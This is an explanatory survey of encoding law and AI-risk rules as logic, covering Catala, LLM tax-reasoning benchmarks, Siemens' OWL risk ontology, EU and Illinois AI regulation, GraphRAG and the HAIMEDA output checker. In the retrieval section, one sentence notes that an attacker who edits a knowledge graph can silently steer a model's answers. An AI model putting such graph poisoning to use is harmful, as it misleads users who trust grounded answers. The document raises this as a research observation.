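Programmers have faced this problem since they began to write law as code. One early project, from 1986, turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program. The more recent Rules as Code movement wants governments to produce an executable version of a law while they draft it. Statutes usually state a general rule first and then add exceptions, sometimes many pages later. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language of the same name, designed with lawyers, that follows this structure.

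Their main example is section 121 of the US tax code. People who sell their main home pay no tax on the first $250,000 of profit. For married couples who file jointly and meet certain conditions, set out in paragraph A, the limit is $500,000. Slightly simplified, the Catala version is:

`definition gain_cap equals $250,000`
`exception definition gain_cap under condition paragraph_A_applies consequence equals $500,000`

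If a couple who meet the conditions make a profit of $600,000, both definitions apply. The word `exception` gives the second one priority, so the couple owe tax on $100,000. A single owner with the same profit would owe tax on $350,000. Without that word, the program would stop with an error, because neither definition would have priority. Merigoux and colleagues regard such a conflict as a sign of a programming mistake or a flaw in the law. Exceptions can have their own exceptions. Each piece of code sits directly below the paragraph of law it translates, so a lawyer can compare the two.

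Writing the code also exposes questions that a reader might miss. Section 121 requires the seller to have owned and lived in the home for two years out of five. The programmer has to know how many days count as two years (730, because a tax regulation defines a year as 365 days) and whether the periods of ownership and residence must overlap (they don't have to). When the team translated the French rules on family benefits, they found a bug in the government's software.

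Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger (2025) estimate in *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* that translating tax law into code takes hours per section, and the French tax code has about 3,500 pages. They trained language models on existing Catala programs and tested them on 89 further provisions. The best models wrote valid syntax for 93% of them. The researchers measured how closely the code resembled human translations, but didn't run it to check whether it gave the right results. In one failure they describe, the model left out an exception that the law introduces with "except in the case of" and added a date that wasn't in the text.

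### Accuracy and the cost of errors in tax cases

Researchers have run such code on US tax law, mostly using SARA, a dataset of tax cases with nine sections of the tax code, edited to remove ambiguity, and expert translations of those sections into Prolog. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, had models work out the tax owed in 100 cases. The models either answered directly, translated both the statutes and the facts into Prolog, or translated only the facts and used the experts' version of the statutes. In the last setup, they also saw five similar cases with correct translations. If a program didn't run, the case counted as a refusal to answer.

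The researchers also estimated what each mistake would cost. Overpaying costs the excess. Underpaying costs a penalty of 20% of the shortfall if the shortfall is more than $5,000 and more than a tenth of the tax owed, and otherwise nothing. A refusal costs $270, which is what the average American spends to file a tax return.

| Model | Method | Right | Wrong | Refused | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
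| GPT-5 | Direct answer | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299.11 |
| GPT-5 | Translates statutes and facts | 53 | 13 | 34 | $122.72 |
| GPT-5 | Translates facts only | 86 | 9 | 5 | $15.78 |
| GPT-4.1 | Direct answer | 48 | 52 | 0 | $532.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | Translates facts only | 87 | 8 | 5 | $247.99 |

GPT-5's direct answers cost more than refusing every case would have, though most were right. When the models translated only the facts, GPT-4.1 made eight errors and GPT-5 made nine, but GPT-4.1's average cost was nearly 16 times as high. Refusals account for $13.50 of the average in both rows, so GPT-4.1's errors cost over $23,000 in total and GPT-5's cost about $230. A few large mistakes dominate these averages, which have wide margins of error. The formula is also lenient, since smaller underpayments cost nothing.

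Models may have seen SARA during training, so *Reasoners or Translators?* (Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues, 2026) changed the numbers in the statutes and cases. On yes-or-no questions that required calculation, GPT-5's direct answers fell from 98% correct to 73%. When it translated the facts for Prolog, it scored 95% before and after the change. Memorized answers may not explain the whole fall, because the false claims in the new questions were within about 5% of the correct amount, which may have made them harder to spot. On questions without calculation, such as whether somebody counts as a dependant, GPT-5 scored 90% when answering directly and 81% with Prolog.

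In both studies, the best results relied on statutes that experts had already coded. Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026), in *DeonticBench*, had models write the rules as well. The best score on 35 hard SARA cases was 44%, and many programs ran but gave wrong answers. Those models are now out of date, and newer ones do far better on a related task. Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*, gave models the official US tax forms and instructions, and had them write a function for every box that requires a calculation. The researchers' program compared the results with sample tax returns, box by box, and sent faulty functions back to the model. They also tried ordinary debugging, in which the model revises the program as a whole. The final test used returns that accountants had prepared and the models hadn't seen:

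| Model | Direct answer with web search | First version of the program | After ordinary debugging | After box-by-box repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |

For the two Claude models, most of the gain came from testing and correcting the code, since the first versions of the code were only slightly better than direct answers, or worse. The paper gives 51 returns for both methods, but its percentages fit 50 for the direct answers and 40 for the programs, so the comparison may not be exact.

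A perfect score also doesn't show that a program is correct, because the test returns exercised only about 73% of the code's branches. Han and colleagues took 50 of Opus 5.5's functions and had an AI agent try to prove that they matched the reference versions. It proved 43 equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Six of those differences were Opus's mistakes. In the seventh, the reference was wrong, since it gave some widowed taxpayers a $400,000 benefit when the instructions specify $200,000.

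Tax forms are easier to translate than statutes because officials already interpreted the law when they wrote the forms. Sarah Lawsky, a law professor who studies tax law as code, told Communications of the ACM that tax software "does not formalize statutes in a meaningful way". Language models may be able to apply simple rules accurately without a logic engine. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), frontier models judged every case correctly when they read two sections of the UK's naturalisation rules directly.

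### Terms with no settled boundary

None of these tests deals with the main objection to law as code, which is that many legal terms have no exact meaning. The philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers a car, but nobody can tell from a dictionary whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor, so somebody has to decide by considering the rule's purpose.

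The San Diego case contains such a term. CalFresh counts income that a recipient "reasonably anticipates", which state guidance explains as income that the recipient and the county find "reasonably certain" to arrive. At the hearing, the man said that his unemployment benefits might end that month. If a programmer had coded "reasonably certain" as "received in each of the past two months", the program would have counted the $900 payments, whereas a caseworker might have found future payments too uncertain to count. The programmer would have taken over a judgement that the guidance leaves to the recipient and the county, and made it in advance for every applicant. The man might never learn that the two-month test existed, and so might be unable to challenge it at a hearing as he could a caseworker's judgement.

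This problem is an example of the formalism trap, which Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge for rules such as the one about warm greetings. Andrew Selbst and four co-authors named the trap in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) while discussing mathematical definitions of fairness. They argue that fairness depends on procedure and context, and that people can contest what it requires. The same is true of "reasonably certain". It matters whether the county asked the man about his payments, and he should be able to dispute its answer, but a two-month test accounts for neither.

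Discretion has drawbacks too, since two caseworkers may treat the same applicant differently. An exact threshold can be legitimate if a body with the authority to set it does so publicly, as in the tax regulation's definition of the length of a year. The objection is strongest when a programmer or a language model sets the threshold and nobody else is told.

The usual reply is to formalize the determinate parts of the law and refer the rest to a person. Merigoux and colleagues intend Catala for areas such as taxes and pensions, where the law rarely calls for judgement. Lorenzo and colleagues note that ordinary logic can model legal reasoning as long as people supply the values of vague terms, as they did for the British Nationality Act. *Programming Languages and Law* (2022) reports that another language, s(LAW), returns several answers that depend on how an ambiguity is resolved.

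For the man in San Diego, a program could calculate the outcome with and without the unemployment benefits. He is over the limit only if they are counted, so a caseworker would have to decide whether the payments were reasonably certain and record why. If his wages alone had exceeded the limit, both calculations would have given the same result and nobody would have needed to make that decision.

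This works only if someone has marked the term as vague, and terms that look exact can be vague too. For example, "household of one" looks like a plain number, but it may be unclear whether it still applies when a lodger shares meals. A model that translates a regulation may choose one reading without flagging the others. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla acknowledge that their rules can't fully capture open-textured standards or official discretion. But their solver only accepts or rejects a notice, and has no verdict for cases that a person should decide. It would treat the man's unemployment benefits as certain income because the case file lists them as income.

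## Rating the risk of AI systems with an ontology at Siemens

Siemens, the German industrial group, has a questionnaire of 33 yes-or-no questions about AI systems, such as whether a system uses a pre-trained model or processes personal data. Experts then apply 63 rules to the answers by hand to find the hazards relevant to a project. In *Automating AI Risk Profiling with LLM-Engineered OWL Axioms and Reasoning*, three Siemens employees, Goyal, Kamath and Shyam Sunder, describe this process as slow, inconsistent and hard to audit. They used a language model to translate the rules into an ontology so that a program could apply them.

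The rules use only the description of a system, not what the system writes or does. They produce a list of relevant hazards but don't rate the system's risk as high or low, so somebody still has to judge how likely and how serious each hazard is.

### Classes, individuals and axioms

The ontology is written in OWL 2, a standard language for ontologies on the web. OWL 2 builds on description logic, a family of logics restricted enough that a program can always determine whether one statement follows from others. It has these main parts:

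| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Class | A kind of thing | AI systems |
| Individual, or instance | One particular thing | The HR department's chatbot |
| Property | A relation between things | "produces output" |
| Subclass axiom | Everything in one class also belongs to another | Every text is an output |
| General concept inclusion | A subclass axiom that can use descriptions instead of class names | Everything that is an AI system and produces text also has a certain hazard |

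A program called a reasoner works out what follows from these statements, including which classes each individual belongs to (automatic classification). The Siemens team used the HermiT reasoner.

The vocabulary comes from two ontologies. AIRO, the AI Risk Ontology, is public and supplies general classes such as AI system, model, output and hazard. GARM is internal to Siemens and extends AIRO with 130 classes, including specific hazards, types of output and levels of automation.

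### One rule, from the form to the hazard

The main example is an invented HR chatbot. It runs without human control, uses a language model fine-tuned on employees' personal data, and produces text. One of the 63 rules flags a risk of hallucination (invented content) if a system has an AI model and produces text, audio, images or video. In a readable OWL notation, this becomes:

`AISystem and (hasModel some AIModel)`
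`and (producesOutput some (Text or Audio or Image or Video))`
`SubClassOf: hasRelevantHazard value Hallucination`

Here "some" means "at least one", and "value" links the system to one named hazard. Goyal and colleagues write that an auditor can trace every hazard to an axiom and to statements about the project. They don't print such a trace, but for the chatbot it would contain these lines:

| Statement | Source |
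|---|---|
| The HR chatbot is an AI system | Project description |
| It has a fine-tuned language model, which is an AI model | Questionnaire |
| It produces an output that is text | Questionnaire |
| Any AI system with a model and at least one of the four types of output has the hazard Hallucination | Rule H045 |
| The HR chatbot has the hazard Hallucination | Inferred by HermiT |

An auditor who disagrees with the last line can see whether they dispute an answer or the rule. The class hierarchy also places the hazard in the broader category of reliability and robustness.

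The team acknowledges that an ordinary rule engine could apply the same rules. They argue for an ontology partly because people can add new types of output without rewriting existing rules. This is only partly true for the hallucination rule, which lists four types by name. If Siemens added 3D models as a separate type, the rule would not apply to them until somebody edited it.

### Why a blank is not a "no"

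OWL reasoners make the open-world assumption, which means that a statement nobody has recorded may still be true. Many databases work the other way. If a passenger isn't on the list for a flight, the airline's software concludes that the passenger isn't booked. The chatbot's description mentions text but not audio, and HermiT won't infer from this that the chatbot produces no audio.

A blank and a "no" can still have the same effect on the hazard list, because a rule that needs audio won't flag anything in either case. The printed description of the chatbot lists only the types of output it has, so a reader can't tell whether someone answered "no" to audio or skipped the question. A hazard's absence from the list doesn't mean that the reasoner has ruled it out.

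The difference matters more for rules about something a system lacks. Suppose Siemens added the rule "if nobody reviews the chatbot's answers, flag a lack of oversight". A program that treats blanks as "no" would flag the chatbot if no reviewer was recorded, while HermiT would flag nothing until somebody stated that there was no reviewer.

Siemens could avoid much of the problem by checking that all 33 questions have answers before the reasoner starts. SHACL, a standard language for testing whether data has the required entries, can do this. The list could also distinguish between hazards whose conditions are provably absent and hazards that remain undecided, much as Amazon's tool distinguishes Invalid answers from Satisfiable ones.

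### What the language model got wrong

The team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. For each rule, it received the GARM vocabulary, the rule in English and one finished example. HermiT then tested the axiom, and the model corrected it if the test failed. People checked how the model had matched questions to classes, and designed the test cases. The first prototype took hours instead of weeks, but every axiom needed at least one correction. The errors fell into five types:

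| Error | Effect | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| One name for both a class and an individual | HermiT rejected the ontology | HermiT's error report |
| A wrong address for an imported ontology | The import failed without a warning | Loading the files in an editor |
| A hazard class where a link to a hazard belonged | The chatbot itself became a hallucination hazard | A test case in HermiT |
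| A label that was too general | Rules about text ignored an output labelled only "modality" | An expected hazard was missing |
| Rules and project data in one file | Reasoning failed in the database used for deployment | Deployment |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that a formal reasoner is essential, since most of these errors are invisible in the code. But a reasoner alone would not have caught all of them. It applied the axiom correctly when it classified the chatbot as a hazard, and a person had to notice that the result was absurd. An axiom stating that nothing can be both an AI system and a hazard would have made this a contradiction, which HermiT reports automatically. The overly general label was harder to catch because its only effect was that a statement was missing.

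The team's explanation of the first error is also doubtful. They write that OWL 2 DL, the version of the language that HermiT uses, forbids giving a class and an individual the same name. The standard allows this and treats the two as separate, so the rejection probably had another cause.

The paper also states that every deployed axiom has a formal proof of consistency, but an axiom that linked text output to the wrong hazard could also be consistent.

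### Two test cases

The team encoded 50 axioms and tested them on the HR chatbot and on a real voice assistant. HermiT took less than a second for each. It flagged 42 hazards for the chatbot and 11 for the voice assistant. For 15 of the axioms, the paper compares the results with experts' assessments, and all 30 decisions agree. The paper doesn't say how many experts took part or whether they judged the systems before seeing the results.

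This is weak evidence that the translation is correct. All 15 hazards applied to the chatbot, so a program that flagged everything would have matched the experts there. Only eight of the 30 decisions, all about the voice assistant, tested whether the axioms avoid flagging hazards that don't apply. Because both systems produce text, both tests would still have passed if the language model had left images and video out of the hallucination rule, and Siemens would have missed the hazard in an image generator.

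A stronger test would use a short program to compare each axiom with its original rule on every possible combination of answers. The hallucination rule, for example, depends on five yes-or-no answers, so there are only 32 combinations to check.

### The EU's risk classes in AIRO

AIRO's creators wanted to help companies determine and document whether a system is high-risk under the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the law has four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring. High-risk uses, such as sorting CVs or scoring exams, are legal but carry duties such as risk management and documentation. Limited-risk systems have transparency duties, and minimal-risk systems have no duties.

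One way for a system to be high-risk is to have a use listed in Annex III of the Act. Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues (2026), in *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance*, describe how rules in SHACL can identify such uses from five facts. One of their examples is Proctify, an invented tool that watches students through a webcam during online exams:

| Fact | Proctify |
|---|---|
| Domain | Education |
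| Purpose | Detecting prohibited behaviour during tests |
| Capability | Facial recognition |
| User | Instructor |
| Subject | Student |

This matches point 3(d) of Annex III, so the tool is probably high-risk. Unlike the Siemens system, these rules assign a risk class, though only the broad one defined in the Act.

AIRO also describes how harm could arise by linking a system to a risk, the risk's source, its direct consequence and its impact on people, and it can record a control at each stage. The researchers revised it through seven versions of the Act. They moved detailed lists, such as purposes and types of harm, into a companion vocabulary called VAIR so that new entries wouldn't change the core. IBM's researchers have reused AIRO, and researchers at Nokia Bell Labs have adopted the five-fact test. Golpayegani and colleagues acknowledge that they evaluated their ontologies on only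 a few illustrative examples.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a more modest format for security compliance, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). It stores catalogues of security controls, a company's plan for implementing them and an assessor's findings as structured data. For example, a catalogue may require a system to lock an account after repeated failed log-ins. The plan and the findings refer to this control by the same identifier, so software can detect controls that the plan omits or that nobody has assessed. OSCAL doesn't infer anything about the system, and a plan can list a control as implemented when it isn't.

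### Late standards and the EU's new deadlines

The Act's duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set these dates when it amended the Act in July 2026, partly because technical standards were late. The European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the requested standards, on quality management for AI providers.

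The duties will begin on the new dates even if the other standards aren't ready. The European Commission had proposed to wait until it could confirm that standards and compliance tools were available, but Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

These "harmonised" standards matter because regulators must presume that a system which conforms to them meets the corresponding requirements. Formal evidence creates no such presumption, so a regulator could reject an OWL classification that a company included in its technical documentation. The Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds set in advance, but it doesn't require a logical proof. Later standards might give formal methods a role, but the only one published so far concerns management processes, so the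 audit gap that Guo and colleagues describe remains.

### What Illinois asks of auditors

Illinois regulates the developers of the most powerful models instead of particular uses. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, imposes its main duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York have similar laws but don't require an audit. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one under the Illinois law.

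The auditor must have experience working with experts in the safety of such models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. In the report, the auditor must state whether the company substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. The company must publish the report within 30 days, with redactions where necessary.

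The audit provisions don't mention formal proof. They refer to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but Bramwell (2026) objects in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the law describes a profession that doesn't exist. Each company also sets the risk thresholds in its own framework, so an auditor could find that a company had followed its framework even if the thresholds were lax.

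The closest thing to a formal requirement is that large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". The law doesn't define the format, so a data file containing a paragraph of ordinary English might qualify. With a shared vocabulary such as AIRO, a program could compare the reported results with the company's thresholds.

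### False answers on the form

HermiT does not check whether the project description is true. One Siemens rule flags legal restrictions on automated decisions if a system processes personal data and runs without human control. If someone wrongly recorded that the HR chatbot processes no personal data, this hazard would disappear from the list. The description would still be consistent, and every remaining hazard would have a valid trace.

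This could have happened with the voice assistant. Its description lists no personal data, although one of the assistant's models converts speech to text, and EU law treats a recording of an identifiable person's voice as personal data. The description may still be right, for example if nobody can identify the speakers, but the paper doesn't report that anyone compared the form with the product.

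An ontology can expose some false answers. Siemens could add an axiom that any system that records identifiable speakers processes personal data. If someone then answered on the form that such a system processed none, HermiT would report a contradiction, provided the question allowed only one answer. HermiT would catch the error only if the person had correctly answered that the system recorded identifiable speakers.

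The same weakness affects classification under the EU's rules, because a system's class often depends on its intended purpose. For example, a company might record that its HR chatbot answers questions about annual leave, while managers also use it to rank job applicants. A program that applies AIRO's five facts would classify the recorded purpose and miss the high-risk use. Providers can also decide that a system listed in Annex III poses no significant risk and so isn't high-risk. They must register the system and document their assessment, which national authorities can ask to see.

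A person who reviews the result may not catch the error either. Golpayegani and colleagues describe VioGén, which Spanish police use to estimate how likely a victim of domestic violence is to be attacked again. Its score depends on a questionnaire that victims answer when they report an attack, and ambiguous questions or poor timing could make the answers inaccurate. Officers could raise the score, but in most cases they trusted it despite warning signs.

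The Illinois law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. The annual audit covers this ban, so auditors have to consider whether a company's statements are true as well as whether its documents agree. To do this, they get access to all reasonably necessary materials, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. An auditor of the Siemens list would need similar access to the voice assistant's code, recordings and logs to find out whether "no personal data" was correct.

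## Ontologies that inform a model and checks on its finished reports

At Siemens, a reasoner applied the ontology and drew the conclusions itself. A company can also put an ontology into a language model's prompt, so that the model has the definitions before it writes. This can reduce errors, but it doesn't show which answers still contain them. Finding those requires comparing the finished text with a source. One system described in 2026 gives the model an ontology in advance, and another checks reports on damaged medical devices after a model has written them.

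### Three ontologies in one prompt

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Ontology-Constrained Neural Reasoning in Enterprise Agentic Systems*, describe the Foundation AgenticOS (FAOS), a platform for companies' AI agents that Tuan developed. For each industry, it has three ontologies:

| Ontology | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role | How somebody in a given job decides and communicates | A product manager watches recurring revenue and customer losses, and can approve new features |
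| Domain | An industry's terms, metrics and regulations | Annual recurring revenue is monthly recurring revenue times 12 |
| Interaction | Who hands work to whom, and who must approve it | A designer passes finished designs and specifications to a senior developer |

When an agent receives a request, a program selects the relevant entries and adds them to the prompt as structured text. No reasoner is involved, so the model can still misread or ignore a definition. FAOS controls tools more strictly, hiding any that don't fit the agent's industry or that fall below a quality threshold. A tool that serves two industries must meet the higher of their thresholds. The experiment tested only the text in the prompt, not the tool filtering.

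### What the 1,800 runs compared

Tuan and Sanyal wrote 50 questions, ten for each of five industries. Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen 2.5 72B and Gemma 4 26B each answered every question three times under four conditions:

- The model received no added facts.
- It received eight paragraphs of plain text, drawn from the same documents as the ontologies.
- It received the ontology entries in their structured form, which took up about 50% more space than the plain text.
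- It received the ontology entries, and a second program rated the answer without changing it.

Claude Sonnet 4 then scored the answers from 0 to 1 on up to four measures: correct terms, correct figures for business metrics, correct regulations, and consistency with the agent's role. With the ontology, Claude's average score for metrics rose from 0.37 to 0.74, and its score for role consistency rose by 0.27. Both measures improved significantly in all three models. Scores for regulations improved significantly only in Qwen, and scores for terms didn't improve significantly in any model.

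Tuan and Sanyal report large effect sizes for metrics and roles, with Kendall's W between 0.46 and 0.64. W measures how consistently the four conditions rank across questions, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for the same order every time. It doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If the condition without facts came last on every question and the other three were in random order, W would be about 0.6. The reported values therefore fit the simple explanation that facts help and their format hardly matters.

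Claude's average scores support this explanation:

| Industry | No added facts | Plain text | Ontology | Ontology and rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial technology | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Insurance | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Healthcare | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Vietnamese banking | 0.47 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Vietnamese insurance | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

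Overall, plain text did at least as well as the ontology, which had a significant advantage only in Gemma's role consistency. Tuan and Sanyal point out that their paragraphs were unusually well organised and that a company's real documents would probably do worse.

The last two columns also give an idea of how noisy the scores are. The model had the same information in both conditions, but its financial technology scores differ by 0.08.

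The test favoured models given either kind of added facts, because the answer key came from the FAOS ontologies. A model can't know the platform's own benchmark for a metric unless somebody supplies it. The judge was also one of the three models under test, and no human expert checked its scores.

### Why the Vietnamese questions gained most

With the ontology, Claude's scores rose by an average of 0.29 in the two Vietnamese industries and 0.12 in the other three. The other two models also improved more in the Vietnamese industries. Tuan and Sanyal attribute the difference to what the models already knew, since American health privacy law appears in many training documents and circulars from Vietnam's central bank appear in few. The questions were in English, so they tested knowledge of Vietnamese rules rather than the Vietnamese language.

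The explanation is plausible, but much of the difference between the two groups of industries arose because the structured format helped less with familiar subjects. With plain text, Claude gained 0.29 in the Vietnamese industries and 0.21 in the others.

The ontology sometimes lowered scores. On a question about the combined ratio, an insurer's claims and expenses as a share of its premiums, Claude scored 0.81 without help, 0.50 with the ontology and 0.93 with plain text. Tuan and Sanyal suspect that the structured entries crowd out what the model knows, and propose supplying only facts that it probably lacks. Their example about security standards for payment cards is weaker evidence of harm, because the score fell from 1.00 to 0.42 with the ontology but was 0.89 in the fourth condition, where the model had the same entries.

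### What a knowledge graph adds to retrieval

In the experiment, the researchers chose the facts for each industry in advance, but a company with thousands of documents needs a program to find the facts relevant to each question. Ordinary retrieval splits the documents into passages, finds those closest in meaning to the question, and adds them to the prompt. This works well if a single passage contains the answer.

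Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, give the example of asking who founded the company Kjaer Weis and in which city that person was born. Answering may need two passages. A passage about the founder's childhood may never mention the company, so a search for text similar to the question can miss that passage. In a knowledge graph, a program can follow one link from the company to the founder and another from the founder to the city.

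An independent test found a large benefit for such questions and almost none for simple ones. Fan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?*, compared ordinary retrieval with five graph methods on six public sets of questions. The figures are the percentage of answers that contained the correct one, when a small model could search once:

| Question set | Type | Ordinary retrieval | Best graph method |
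|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | General | 46.6 | 48.3 |
| PopQA | General | 32.1 | 32.8 |
| TriviaQA | General | 58.6 | 57.7 |
| HotpotQA | Multi-step | 19.0 | 46.7 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Multi-step | 35.5 | 62.6 |
| MuSiQue | Multi-step | 21.0 | 48.0 |

The average gain was 0.5 percentage points on general questions and 27 points on multi-step ones. The comparison somewhat favors graphs, because for each question set it compares the best of five graph methods with a single ordinary one. The model, Qwen 2.5 7B, is also far weaker than current ones. The advantage of graphs shrank when Fan and colleagues used larger models, but it remained when they let the model search repeatedly.

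Graphs also take more computation to build and sometimes to use. In the tests by Xiang and colleagues, ordinary retrieval put about 900 tokens (words or word fragments) into the prompt for each question about novels. One graph method needed about 1,000, but another needed more than 330,000.

Whether a graph helps also depends on the documents. *Enhancing LLMs with Context-Specific Knowledge for Mitigating Misinformation in SMEs* (2026) found that ordinary retrieval gave better answers than graph-based retrieval from a small set of documents for Australian businesses, because few links connected the documents. An airline with one refund policy would probably gain little from a graph.

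### How a model can misuse a retrieved fact

A model can still answer wrongly when the retrieved facts are right. In tests, *STEM* (2026), a graph retrieval system, found the right evidence for about 87% of the questions, but the model answered about 5% of those questions incorrectly. In an example from *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026), a model with 3 billion parameters received a passage that named the director of *Schindler's List*, but answered "Liam Neeson", who acted in the film.

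A model may also rely on its memory instead of the graph. The system in *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) weighs the two against each other, but it sometimes chose an outdated memory when the graph was current.

The opposite error occurs when the graph is wrong and the model relies on it. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, tested six models on 125 questions using facts from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph. Their average F1 score, measured on the words of the answer, was 0.63 with the right facts, 0.30 with no facts, and 0.23 with facts from an unrelated question. Canedo warns that the models don't detect a wrong set of facts, so an attacker who can edit the graph can influence their answers without leaving a visible instruction in the prompt.

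Failed retrieval may still be the more common problem. *Co-LMLM* (2026) analyzed a very small model that looks up facts as it writes, and found that most errors came from missing or unsuitable search results, while few came from misusing a fact the model had found.

### Checking a damage report against the notes

In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026) run their main check after the language model has written its text. Their system, HAIMEDA, helps a German expert who assesses damaged medical devices for insurers, courts and public authorities. An 8-billion-parameter language model, fine-tuned on 899 past reports, drafts each chapter from the expert's notes. The model runs on a local computer because the expert is not allowed to send case files to outside services.

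Before the model starts, a logical check tests the notes for missing information. One rule requires the device's category, plus either its type and serial number or the party involved and a description of the damage. If the notes don't meet this rule, the system blocks the draft.

After the model has written a chapter, a program extracts its dates, identifiers and amounts and looks for each of them in the notes. Sigloch and Benzmüller illustrate this with a date and a device identifier:

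| | Notes | Draft | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2024-11-03 | 03.11.2024 | Match, because both mean 3 November 2024 |
| Identifier | BF-1HTJ0 | BF-1HTJO | Mismatch, because a zero has become the letter O |

A tired reader could miss the second error. The program always finds it if it recognises both strings as identifiers. But an exact match doesn't show that the draft uses a value correctly. If the notes give a repair cost of €4,800 and a replacement value of €7,200, and the draft swaps them, both amounts still appear in the notes.

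Free text needs a softer comparison, since a correct sentence can use entirely different words. Suppose the notes contain the sentence "The endoscope fell off the trolley during cleaning", and consider two possible sentences in the draft:

- "While a nurse was cleaning it, the endoscope dropped from the cart."
- "The endoscope fell off the trolley during surgery."

The first is an acceptable paraphrase, apart from the nurse. The second is false, but it repeats seven of the eight words in the notes, so it would score higher in a comparison of words alone.

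HAIMEDA therefore also compares meanings. A neural network turns each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. One measure scores the similarity of two vectors a distance *d* apart as (1 − *d*/2) × 100%, so identical vectors score 100% and vectors 0.5 apart score 75%. The system combines this with four other measures, including shared keywords, into an overall score. It also computes a confidence score from how closely the five measures agree. By default, a sentence counts as supported if its overall score is above 45% and its confidence is above 40%.

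These thresholds can't separate every true sentence from every false one. Sigloch and Benzmüller explain that a plausible invention may lie very close to a true statement. Replacing "during surgery" with "during cleaning" might barely change the score but greatly affect who pays.

### Detection rates, false alarms and working hours

The researchers tested each part of the system 100 times, using correct statements from real reports, texts with inserted errors and texts with information removed:

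| What the system checked | Method | Invented content detected | Missing content detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required information in the notes | Logical rules | Not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, identifiers and amounts | Exact matching | 83% | 90% |
| Phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

Exact matching missed 17% of the invented values. In *Leveraging AI in Data-Sensitive Domains*, a master's thesis on the same system, Sigloch (2025) attributes this to the patterns that recognise dates, identifiers and numbers in the text. If no pattern fits an unusual serial number, the program never compares it. More patterns would catch more invented values, but nobody can prove that a list of patterns covers everything a model might write.

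The paper does not report a false alarm rate, although its tests included correct statements that could have been used to measure it. This makes the detection rates hard to judge. Even if the rate were only 10%, the expert would have to look into four false alarms in a chapter with 40 correct statements.

Sigloch and Benzmüller also report that HAIMEDA cut the time needed for a report by 30%. One expert, who had helped to develop the system, wrote three reports with it and three without. The thesis gives the hours:

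| Task | Without HAIMEDA | With HAIMEDA |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 6 | 3 |
| Research | 3 | 2 |
| Final review | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

The saving came from drafting and research, while the final review took twice as long. The expert never used the drafting model alone, so the study can't show how much longer the review would have taken without the checker. With three reports on each side, differences between the cases could also explain part of the saving. The expert gave 4.5 out of 5 to the check of dates, identifiers and numbers, but only 2.5 to the check of statements.

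### Making errors rarer and catching the rest

An ontology in the prompt can reduce the number of errors, while a checker helps an expert find them. Suppose a model invents a detail in 20 of 100 reports. If the ontology halves that number, ten faulty reports remain, and nobody knows which. A checker alone that detects 72% of the inventions would show the expert where to look in about 14 of the original 20 and leave about six undetected. With both, about three would remain undetected if the checker worked equally well on the errors left after the prompt was improved. It might not, because those errors may be more plausible.

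Tuan and Sanyal acknowledge that FAOS controls the model's input but doesn't check its output against the ontology. They propose a validator that would accept an answer only if the ontology defines its terms, its metrics lie within the ontology's ranges, its workflows follow the recorded handoffs, and the regulations it cites are on the list for that industry.

Tuan and Sanyal haven't built the check, and its rule about metrics would need care. The domain ontology stores healthy ranges, so a truthful report of an insurer's combined ratio would fail the check if the ratio were outside its range. They also suggest using an OWL reasoner to reject answers that contradict the ontology, but an invented regulation might pass under the open-world assumption.

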